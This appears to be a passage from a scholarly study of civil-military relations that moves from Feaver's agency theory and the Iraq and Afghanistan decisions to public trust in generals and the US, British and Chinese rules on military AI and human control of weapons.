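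The condition leaves out much of Feaver's model. It treats the chance of detection as fixed, but in the model civilians choose how closely to watch, based on the burden of watching and how they expect officers to behave. It also reduces the gain to one number, though Feaver derived it from the gap between what civilians and officers want, which for officers includes particular policies, freedom from interference and honour. An officer with a strong sense of honour may obey an order even when nobody could catch him disobeying. The condition also ignores ambiguity. An honest estimate that turns out too high looks the same as a padded one, so civilians can punish an officer who was working.

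Feaver limited his theory to countries where officers accept that civilians may punish them, which excludes many states with a history of coups. *Agency Theory* argues that he was too cautious, because bodies such as the African Union can impose penalties that a weak government can't.

In July 2003, Owens used Feaver's theory to defend Rumsfeld. He listed the leaks before the Iraq war and officers' criticism of the occupation plans as examples of shirking. Some of those critics turned out to be right. This is consistent with Feaver's definition, under which officers shirk if they don't do what civilians asked, even when the request is unwise.

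### The Iraq surge, 2006 to 2007

For three years after the invasion, Bush did what the normal theory recommends. General George Casey, who commanded the coalition from 2004, planned to train Iraqi forces, hand security over to them and bring Americans home. He told Payne that he had received many questions from Washington but little guidance (*Bargaining with the Military*, 2023). Casey thought Iraq's main problem was that its political groups had not come to terms, and that extra American troops could reduce the violence only temporarily.

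By the spring of 2006 Bush had told his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, that the strategy was not working, but in July he still said publicly that he relied on Casey's judgement. That summer Casey tried twice to restore order in Baghdad with Iraqi troops in a leading role. Many did not turn up, and some of those who did took part in the sectarian killing.

Payne's interviews suggest that Bush waited because overruling his generals before the November congressional elections would have been politically dangerous. Democrats wanted to start withdrawing troops, and a quarrel with the commanders would have helped them. Bush imposed his own view only after the Republicans had lost the elections and Rumsfeld had left office.

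Bush got much of his advice from outside the chain of command. A White House aide, Meghan O'Sullivan, had spent months consulting General David Petraeus, who was then rewriting the army's counterinsurgency manual in Kansas. When she asked how many troops he would want as commander, he answered, "Everything you can get your hands on." Jack Keane, a retired general, briefed the president directly. The Joint Chiefs objected that a larger deployment would strain the forces and leave too few for a crisis elsewhere, and they doubted that it would work. In December Bush visited them in their conference room and promised to enlarge the army and the Marine Corps, which addressed part of their objection. In January 2007 he announced that he would send five more brigades under Petraeus. Casey, who had come to accept a smaller increase, was surprised by the number. Casey later told Keane that Keane was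 promoting a policy "for which you are not accountable".

Violence fell sharply over the next year or so. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, credits the new strategy and repeats the reporter Bob Woodward's account that senior officers kept resisting after Bush had decided. Sunni tribes in western Iraq had begun to turn against al-Qaeda before the brigades arrived, so the extra troops were not the only cause. The Islamic State's capture of Mosul, Iraq's second city, in 2014 gives some support to Casey's view that the relief would be temporary, though American forces had by then been gone for more than two years.

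Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, argues that the surge proves neither side of the theoretical debate correct. If Bush had deferred to his commanders, he would not have sent the troops. If he had simply overruled them, senior officers might have revolted publicly and destroyed support for the policy. Feaver worked on the National Security Council staff during the decision, so he was judging a process he had taken part in. He is persuasive about the political risk, but Bush spent months avoiding it during some of the worst violence of the war, and the delay harmed soldiers and Iraqis.

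### The Afghanistan review, 2009, and its aftermath

President Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and soon sent more troops to Afghanistan. He gave the command to General Stanley McChrystal, who warned in an assessment at the end of August that the mission would probably fail without more forces. On 21 September, while Obama was still reviewing the strategy, *The Washington Post* published the leaked assessment. McChrystal then asked for about 40,000 more troops, one of several options. In a speech in London, he also dismissed the kind of narrower campaign that Vice President Joe Biden favoured.

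The leak made McChrystal's private assessment public, so if Obama refused the troops and the war went badly, everyone would know that his commander had warned him. Nobody has shown that McChrystal arranged the leak, and his assessment may have been entirely honest. But Obama came to suspect the military of working against him. He asked Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether officers were undercutting him because they disliked his politics.

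General James Cartwright, the vice chairman, was willing to work on smaller options when the other chiefs were not, which made it easier for Obama to depart from the main recommendation. In December Obama sent 30,000 troops and said they would begin to come home in July 2011. McChrystal lost his command in June 2010, after a magazine quoted his staff mocking civilian officials, and Petraeus replaced him.

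The extra troops pushed the Taliban back in parts of the south, but the gains did not last, and the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. The review had focused on troop numbers, but the larger mistake may have been political. Texas National Security Review's *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command* describes how the Americans built an Afghan army modeled on their own without settling whether Afghanistan could sustain it. It says presidents let such questions go partly because they did not want to look like meddlers.

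The mistrust also affected policy on Iraq. In 2011 commanders wanted to keep more than 20,000 troops there after that year's withdrawal deadline, and months of bargaining brought the number down. Mullen then warned the White House in a memorandum that going below 10,000 risked failure. He told Payne that this was his "best military advice, period", but the president's staff thought critics in Congress would use the memorandum against Obama. They again turned to Cartwright, who helped them design a force of about 5,000. In the end all the troops left. Mullen may have been doing what Kohn said the chiefs had owed Johnson, but the White House treated his advice as pressure.

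### The right to be wrong

Feaver argues that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." He wants officers to warn against a foolish war as strongly as necessary, and then to fight it faithfully if the president insists. He writes that the republic is better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". Voters can remove a president who chooses badly but not a general who quietly blocks a policy, so an officer who shirks for good reasons still takes a decision away from the public.

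KUNC's *President's Wrong Is His Right* (2011) applies the principle to Obama's June 2011 decision to bring the extra troops home from Afghanistan. It calls the decision extraordinarily risky and suggests that he may have had an electoral motive, but accepts that he was entitled to make it.

Others think this is too much to expect of officers whose soldiers will die for the mistake. A Hoover Institution essay on Iraq argues that the Constitution requires officers to follow the president's orders, but not to keep quiet about a bad plan or to stay in uniform and carry it out. FPRI's essay says that officers may retire, resign or ask for another post when civilians refuse to listen, and that those who stay and fail to give candid advice are guilty of dereliction. The journalist Mark Perry goes further in his history of the Pentagon. Reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Is the Pentagon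 at War Against America's Presidents?* criticise him for presuming that military judgement should sometimes override the president's in wartime.

The record from 1964 to 2011 is a poor basis for Perry's presumption. A rule that deferred to generals whenever they felt strongly that lives were at stake might have produced a larger occupation force in 2003, if Shinseki's view had prevailed over Franks's. It would also have stopped the surge, and in 1965 it would probably have led to a bigger war in Vietnam. Officers were confident in all three cases, and a president could not have told from their confidence who was right.

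Bush handled the Joint Chiefs carefully in 2006 partly because a threatened resignation puts pressure on a president. The right to be wrong that Feaver grants civilian leaders also has a weakness. It is easiest to defend when those leaders, and the voters who will judge them, have heard the case against their plans. Johnson hid the scale of the Vietnam War from Congress and the public. In 2003 Americans heard Shinseki's estimate only because a senator asked him for it.

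## How officers influence what the public thinks, 2002 to 2026

Few Americans who followed the argument over Shinseki's estimate could check his reasoning or Wolfowitz's, so they had to decide whom to believe. Political scientists have since measured how much an officer's opinion affects such decisions.

### Generals and support for war

In the summer of 2012, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 5,500 Americans online about real and hypothetical military interventions abroad. It told some that senior military leaders favoured the intervention, others that the leaders opposed it, and the rest nothing about military opinion. Golby, Dropp and Feaver compared the answers in *Listening to the Generals* (2013), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. According to CNAS's summary, *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), military opposition cut support for an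 intervention by 7 percentage points and military backing raised it by 3. Support shifted the most among Republicans.

A seven-point drop in public support can erase a narrow majority for a war, but not a large one. Feaver had counted leaks to the press as a form of shirking, and this effect suggests why an officer who dislikes a mission might leak. It also gives presidents a reason to seek generals' public backing. Generals' support may have a smaller effect because people already expect them to favour a war.

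*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) used a larger series of experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews, to examine why opinion moved. The officers' view mainly changed how legitimate people thought the mission was, and had less effect on how likely they thought it was to succeed. This kind of analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both those beliefs and support for the mission, so it is weaker evidence than the 7- and 3-point shifts in opinion. If it is right, officers have the most influence on whether people think the country ought to undertake a mission, although their expertise is in judging whether it will work.

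In real debates, people also hear from the president. In *Danger Close*, a Stanford dissertation, Robinson (2018) told respondents that the military and the president disagreed. The military's view still moved opinion, regardless of the president's or the respondent's party. Both retired and serving officers had influence.

Endorsing a candidate seems to achieve much less. During the 2012 presidential race, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012), in *Military Campaigns*, told some of 2,517 registered voters that "most members of the military and veterans" supported Barack Obama. They told others the same about his opponent, Mitt Romney, and told a third group nothing. Obama's support was 48 percent whichever candidate the military was said to prefer, and 45 percent in the group told nothing. Among independents, news of military support raised his share from 32 to 41 percent, but each group had only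 about 100 independents, so chance could easily produce that gap. The gain shrank to 4 points, which was not statistically significant, when the researchers included independents who leaned towards one candidate.

### Who trusts the military

Robinson found that an officer's influence depended heavily on whether people regarded the military as a credible source. By that measure, officers start with a large advantage over others who argue about AI. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a poll of 1,001 American adults, 61 percent had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military, compared with 27 percent for the presidency, 20 percent for large technology companies and 9 percent for Congress. Confidence in the military had been 82 percent in both 2003 and 2009. It is also high worldwide, with a median of 72 percent for national militaries in Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions*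 (2026), which draws on polls in more than 140 countries.

American parties now differ sharply in their confidence in the military. In June 2026, 88 percent of Republicans had high confidence in it, compared with 61 percent of independents and 42 percent of Democrats. Two years earlier, the parties were nearly level, according to Gallup's *U.S. Confidence in Institutions Mostly Flat, but Police Up*. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* reported that after Donald Trump returned to office, confidence rose 18 points among Republicans and fell 21 points among Democrats within a year. These shifts offset each other, so the national total hardly moved. The military's performance can't have changed that much in twelve months, and Gallup suggests that confidence in institutions may depend more on who controls them than on how well they perform.

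People also judge officers' right to speak by whether they expect to agree with them. For *More Deferential but Also More Political*, Krebs and Ralston (2021) asked 913 Americans questions from a 1998–99 survey again in June 2021, when Joe Biden was president and Republican politicians were calling the top generals "woke". The share of Republicans who thought it proper for the military to advocate its preferred policies in public had fallen from nearly 90 percent to 69 percent, while the share of Democrats had fallen only from 77.5 percent to 71 percent. Robinson similarly found in an experiment that respondents did not object in principle to retired officers taking part in politics, but considered those who sided with the other party less credible.

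A general who vouched for an AI system in 2026 would therefore probably persuade more Republicans than Democrats, and a change of president could reverse that. Retired officers may keep more of the public's trust across parties. Maese reports in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that 70 percent of Democrats would trust someone with military experience to do well in elected office, but that question covers all veterans, not only former generals.

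### The television analysts

The Pentagon has used the public's trust in retired officers before. From 2002, under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, it courted those who worked as military analysts on television and radio. A later official inquiry, quoted in Reason's *Pentagon Concludes*, counted 147 events for 74 analysts by 2008. These were 114 conference calls with generals and senior officials, 22 meetings at the Pentagon and 11 trips to Iraq and Guantánamo Bay. Rumsfeld, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or both took part in 20 of them.

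*Message Machine*, Barstow's 2008 investigation for *The New York Times*, opens with one of the trips, in the summer of 2005, when human rights groups were calling for the closure of the Guantánamo detention centre. Officials flew a group of analysts to Cuba for a carefully arranged tour, on a jet that Vice President Dick Cheney normally used. In a later article, excerpted by Free Government Information, a website about access to official documents, Barstow wrote that the programme had tried to turn the analysts into "surrogates" and "message force multipliers" for the administration. He won a Pulitzer Prize for the work. According to the citation, on The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by David Barstow*, many of the retired generals had undisclosed ties to companies that benefited from the policies they defended.

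The official inquiries were less critical of the Pentagon. Its inspector general cleared the programme in January 2009, but withdrew the report that May because it was flawed. In July the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found no evidence that the department had hidden its outreach or paid for favourable comment, according to The Washington Times (2011). The Department of Defense Inspector General's second report, *Review of Matters Related to the Office of the Assistant Secretary* (2011), concluded that the programme had complied with policy. It found that, apart from two classified briefings, the analysts had received no special access compared with the mainstream press or other groups the Pentagon briefed. It identified no financial benefit to analysts with ties to contractors, but found that the department needed guidelines on the purpose, membership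 and activities of such groups.

These findings mostly concern whether officials broke rules. Viewers would have wanted to know whether the analyst explaining the war had a stake in it, and the analysts or the networks could have told them. The finding on money also rested on interviews, which are weak evidence because an analyst with a conflict of interest has a reason to deny it.

In a separate Pentagon programme, Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, ordered retired senior officers who worked as "senior mentors" to disclose such interests in public financial statements. According to POGO's *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program*, 98 percent of those from the navy, the Marines and three combatant commands then left. Some may have left simply because they valued their privacy.

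### What people think of military AI

Few people have direct experience of military AI, so they have to judge it from something more familiar. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined what they rely on. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

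| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Makes suggestions to a person during operations | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts on its own | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

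In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the weapon that acted alone was rated lowest in every country. Its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described a defensive system, so an offensive one might have been rated lower.

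The best predictor of a person's answers was how strongly they believed AI was good for society, for example by helping the economy or helping governments handle crises. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, after allowing for other attitudes, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to average support across the six uses, but it clearly reduced support for the autonomous weapon.

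People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, which surprised the researchers. They may want their own country to have a powerful technology that its rivals are developing, but a survey taken at one moment can't confirm this or show that any of these attitudes causes another. Country accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. The sample omitted Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have seen more of AI in war.

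Jungherr and colleagues did not test whether hearing from officers changes these views, and the experiments by Golby, Feaver and Dropp covered wars and candidates, not AI. So the effect of a general's endorsement on support for an AI system is unknown. It could be larger than 3 points because people know less about targeting software than about wars, or smaller because they already have opinions about AI from using it in daily life. If the pattern from wars holds, a general who warned that a system was not ready would sway more people than one who praised it.

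The public objects to weapons that act without a person, but some systems already in use have a different problem. A survey respondent might well have put Lavender in the more acceptable category of software that identifies potential targets, although the Israeli officers said that the person who approved its targets did hardly any checking. The survey question did not specify how long the human reviewer had or what the reviewer could see. Few people other than those who have worked in a targeting cell can explain why those details matter.

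### Who may speak, and about what

A serving officer with that experience may not be free to share it. Much of the detail is secret, and the Pentagon reviews what serving members publish on military matters. American military law makes it a crime for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president, Congress or the defence secretary, and department policy bars serving members from campaigning for candidates. Officers can speak more freely before congressional committees, whose members can ask for their personal opinion.

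Retired officers must still protect secrets. The ban on contemptuous words formally covers those who draw retired pay from the regular forces, but prosecutors have hardly ever used it. Retired officers may otherwise promote a weapon, endorse a candidate or sign a court brief, as some did in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. American rules therefore restrict serving officers, who have the most current knowledge, more than retired officers, who may have a business interest.

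The main limit on retired officers is custom, and it has weakened. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and 21 other retired generals and admirals endorsed Bill Clinton, whom opponents had attacked for avoiding service in Vietnam. In 2000 George W. Bush received more than 80 such endorsements. Two later chairmen, Mullen and Dempsey, called for an end to the practice, but campaigns ignored them. Richard Danzig, who organised Obama's endorsements in 2008, compared the competition for endorsements to an arms race in which neither side dares to disarm alone.

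Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To* sensibly proposes that public debate give officers special attention on a mission's cost, length, possible harm to civilians and chance of success. They deserve no more attention than anyone else on how important the goal is or what else the country should spend money on, and so no special attention on the overall decision to fight. For AI, this would give special weight to an officer's view of whether operators can check a program's suggestions under fire, but not to his view that the remaining errors are acceptable.

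Listeners may not keep to this division even when the speaker does. If the 2018 experiments are right, people who hear that generals approve of a mission conclude that it is legitimate as well as feasible. Many Americans would also let officers make the decision. Only 43 percent of those whom Krebs and Ralston surveyed agreed that high-ranking civilians should have the final say on using force, down from 53 percent in the late 1990s. A politician who wants to end an argument about an AI system could exploit this deference by having a general speak about it publicly.

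Krebs and Ralston want officers to keep out of public policy campaigns. Golby and colleagues also fear that the military will be politicised, but they oppose silencing officers and recommend more testimony to Congress, where officers can give "measured and qualified advice". These positions are closer than they look, because elected members choose the questions a witness answers at a hearing. A senator could ask a general how often operators reject a program's targets, and ask a retired general which AI companies pay him. The 74 analysts, by contrast, chose what to tell their viewers about their business interests.

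## Who wrote the first rules for military AI, 2012 to 2024

Officers played little public part in writing the first American rules for military AI. Civilian officials drafted most of them, and technology executives led the work on others. Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, issued the oldest, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. Paul Scharre, a civilian official who had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the group that drafted it. The directive had its first major update in January 2023, as Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Kathleen Hicks, also a civilian deputy secretary, signed that version. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then working at the Pentagon, was responsible for revising the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

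The central requirement has stayed the same since 2012. Designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision did not clarify this phrase. American diplomats have defended its vagueness at United Nations talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. For example, a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while the operator of a drone over a town may have an hour to decide whether to fire.

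Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as calling for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who studies the area and decides to launch can satisfy the rule even if the weapon then operates on its own.

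### The senior review

Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the officials who review each weapon decide what it means case by case. Suppose the navy wants a drone boat that finds and attacks enemy ships by itself. Before formal development begins, the civilian under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a four-star officer. They check that the boat will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.

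Before the navy can put the boat into service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. The reviewers then ask for realistic test results, trained operators, controls that those operators can readily understand and a completed legal review. If the navy later makes a substantial change to the algorithm, the targets or the place of use, the review starts again.

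Both under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must agree, so the vice chairman can block a weapon that the under secretaries want. In the 2012 version of the directive, the chairman held this power. On most other matters the Joint Chiefs can only advise. But the deputy secretary, a civilian, can bypass the vice chairman by waiving the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

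A working group with members from six civilian offices and four parts of the Joint Staff supports the reviewers. The armed services have no seats in the group, but they design and test the weapons and certify operators. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff writes the joint doctrine, and combatant commanders may use the weapons only in ways the reviewers approved.

The directive also addresses how much error to accept. Its glossary calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it states does not mean "never engaging targets". The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. For autonomous weapons, a civilian office therefore has formal charge of a question that the Israeli army, by its officers' account, decided for itself with Lavender. Commanders still matter, because an attack counts as unintended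 only if it hits something they or the operators did not mean to hit, or causes more harm than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

### What escapes the review

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard by shooting at incoming weapons and other equipment
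- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous often depends on the definition of a selected target. A missile is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects a group for it to attack, such as a particular formation of tanks. If the operator sends it to attack a model of tank wherever it finds one, the missile is autonomous and the review applies.

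The directive exempts software that finds and ranks targets for a person to choose from. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it barely covers decision-support systems such as Maven. These exclusions made sense in 2012, when the worry was a missile that nobody could call back, but they make less sense if the person choosing the targets barely checks them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones abroad.

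Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. In 2023 officials would not tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since used its annual defence acts to require the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and explain any waiver in an unclassified notice. These requirements let legislators follow decisions but give them no vote on the weapons.

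### Whether the directive still stands

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on speeding up military AI raised doubts about the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But in June a defence official told NOTUS that the department maintained the directive, under which "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official confirmed that the directive was still in force but misdescribed it, since its review exists to decide when a weapon may select and attack targets without an operator.

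In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had published no new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, made a military case against haste. He argued that if a poorly tested weapon killed an ally's civilians, that ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick such weapons into making mistakes. Horowitz was less worried about the policy revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

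Congress may take over part of the drafting. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law and require systems to allow human supervision and record how they select targets. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, according to Arms Control Today. A deputy secretary can replace a predecessor's directive but would have to follow a statute.

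### Maven and the general's AI centre

Officers had more influence over the software than over the rules. Robert Work, a deputy defence secretary and retired Marine colonel, created Project Maven by memorandum in April 2017. Its first task was narrow: labelling objects such as vehicles and people in drone video from the war against the Islamic State, which analysts were struggling to keep up with. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the air force led the project, and Colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day. Troops were using the first algorithms by the end of that year. Work's memorandum set deadlines and tasks but no new limits on how commanders could use the results.

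Google supplied image-recognition tools, and most of its staff did not learn of this until early 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in "the business of war". The company replied that its software flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. That June it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

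The protesters had no public office, yet they changed which company the Pentagon could use. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why governments are exposed to this. A government gets the best work from private experts by leaving them free, but it then gives up some control over them. Johansen and Kruck find that in recent decades the United States first built up skills jointly with companies, then relied on voluntary guidelines, then tried to build its own capacity, and finally turned to binding rules. Rapid technical change pushes officials towards leaving companies alone, while rivalry with another great power pushes them towards control. Officials face both pressures with AI, which helps to explain why no approach has lasted.

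In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary and a former Boeing executive, ordered the department to create a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread the use of AI across its work. Jack Shanahan, who is no relation, became its first director, and a Marine general succeeded him. Both generals worked under civilian officials. In 2022 the department folded the centre into a new office for data and AI. Its first head, Craig Martell, was a technology manager from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and his appointment moved the leadership of military AI from generals to a civilian without a change in the law.

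### Executives write the principles

The department asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, for ethical principles in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board. Other members came from technology companies and universities, and one, William McRaven, was a retired admiral. The board consulted officers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners for more than a year and held public sessions. Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles in February 2020, and the centre under Jack Shanahan was responsible for coordinating their use.

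| Principle | What the department undertook |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand how the AI works, with methods and data they can audit |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and the department tests it within them |
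| Governable | People can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves |

Esper's version was weaker in places. The board had proposed to "avoid" unintended bias, while the adopted text uses "minimize". The board's text on switching systems off also covered behaviour that might escalate a conflict, which the final text omits. Officials may have preferred promises they could keep, since nobody can remove all bias from a system. The 2023 directive gave the principles some practical force by requiring weapons reviewers to check for consistency with them. But the principles contain no numerical thresholds, so a commander deciding how low a targeting score to accept would find no answer in them.

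Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, with Robert Work as his deputy. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. The commissioners included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior figures from Microsoft and Google, but no serving officers. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the department to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and called for much higher public spending on research. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that properly tested ones could comply with the laws of war and that Russia and China would probably not honour a ban.

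These companies knew the technology better than almost anyone in government, and Congress had good reason to ask them. They also sold computing services to the department and stood to gain from the spending the commission proposed. The public knew where Schmidt's colleagues worked, unlike the retired generals on television, whose work for defence contractors had been unknown to viewers. The main problem was therefore the sellers' large role in advising the government on how much to buy, rather than disclosure. The officers who would use the products appeared mostly as witnesses.

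### The 2024 memorandum

Civilian staff at the National Security Council led the drafting of the next major rule, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented it at the National Defense University, where officers study strategy, and warned that the country could lose its lead if it adopted AI too slowly. Under an accompanying framework, agencies could not, for example, let AI estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people overseeing the estimate. They also had to assess the risks of other sensitive uses and monitor how systems performed.

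This framework covered some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, and it also applied to intelligence agencies. It lasted less than two years, until Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's and the accompanying guidance. The new memorandum still calls for testing and holds commanders accountable, but it left most of the detail to policies that officials had yet to write.

### People decide on nuclear use

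Nearly everybody involved agreed that AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons should be limited. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then the department's most senior officer working on AI, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use it. In 2021 the commission asked the president to state publicly that only people could authorise a nuclear attack and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China, and four official texts on the subject followed.

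| Text | Who wrote it | What it reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Defense Department | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Framework with Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | National Security Council staff | The same, as a ban on agencies doing otherwise |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The American and Chinese leaders, meeting in Peru | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
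| Defence act for fiscal 2025, December 2024 | Congress | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision |

The word "informing" matters most because a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning depends on what the sensors and their software report. Under the first two texts, a person must remain involved at that stage. The understanding with Xi Jinping, China's leader, covers only the final decision, so it would permit a machine to warn a president of incoming missiles. It is also a political statement with no inspections. The defence act sets a policy but no penalty, and the framework lapsed with Biden's memorandum. The public text of Trump's replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex.

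The Senate committee's 2026 bill would go further and forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

A rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not ensure civilian control. Such a rule would have allowed Eisenhower's predelegation, under which an officer could have launched a weapon without hearing from the president. The American texts refer to the president's decisions, but the wording Biden and Xi agreed on would also allow a general to decide.

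### Britain and China

Britain's best-known inquiry took place in Parliament, where the House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems in 2023. Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. One member, Lord Houghton, had been chief of the defence staff, the head of the British armed forces. He sat as a legislator rather than a witness, which gave the committee military knowledge of its own, although members of the Lords are not elected.

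The committee's report that December, *Proceed with Caution*, asked the government to define autonomous weapons, give Parliament a central part in decisions about them, ensure human control throughout a system's life and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. The Ministry of Defence already had a policy of "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American wording. Ministers declined to adopt a definition, and the committee could not make them change the rules, though its inquiry produced a public record.

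China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In 2018 its diplomats backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once launched. Xi heads the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Below him, a party committee in each unit makes the major decisions.

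This arrangement could make China slower to delegate decisions to machines. A drone swarm that picks its own targets acts without a committee's approval, and a local commander who controls one gains freedom that the party has tried to deny him. But the party's distrust of its officers also gives it a reason to prefer software. Its "five incapables" criticism accuses some commanders of being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The party might consider a program that headquarters designs and monitors safer than such an officer, and so delegate more to machines and less to people in the field. Outsiders have little evidence for either outcome because the Chinese military's internal rules are secret. Xi's interest is easier to judge on nuclear weapons, since a leader who guards his command so closely has reason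 to keep the final decision away from both generals and machines.

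## What AI changes in military advice and civilian oversight, 2018 to 2026

The American rules of 2012 to 2024 dealt mainly with weapons. Officers can also use AI earlier, when they work out how many troops a mission needs or which plan to recommend, and the civilians who receive this advice may not know what the software contributed to it. Scholars described how such tools would likely affect civilian control before most officers had them. Researchers have since tested some of these predictions on soldiers, cadets and AI models, with mixed results.

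### Advice that nobody can explain

Risa Brooks, a critic of Huntington's ideal of the apolitical officer, expected AI to widen the information asymmetry between officers and civilians. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks, 2018), she argued that members of Congress and political appointees would need technical training to challenge a general whose case rested on a program's output, which the general might be unable to explain. Officers would have new opportunities to shirk, because they could present their preferred plan as the result of the analysis. Civilians might suspect them of this even when they were honest.

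Brooks took her example from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it made a move so strange that Lee left the room to think about it, and it went on to win. Brooks imagined a general bringing a president a similarly strange recommendation. The president might ignore it or consult a different system, and either response would weaken the general's influence. A president would also have to decide on a war plan before seeing the result, whereas Lee learned within hours that the program had won.

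Brooks also expected trouble between officers and engineers. As companies supplied more of the skills needed for war, officers' own area of expertise would shrink, and some might campaign to defend it. She cited General Matthew Ridgway, who worked against Eisenhower's strategy of massive nuclear retaliation in the 1950s because he feared it would take the conduct of war away from the military.

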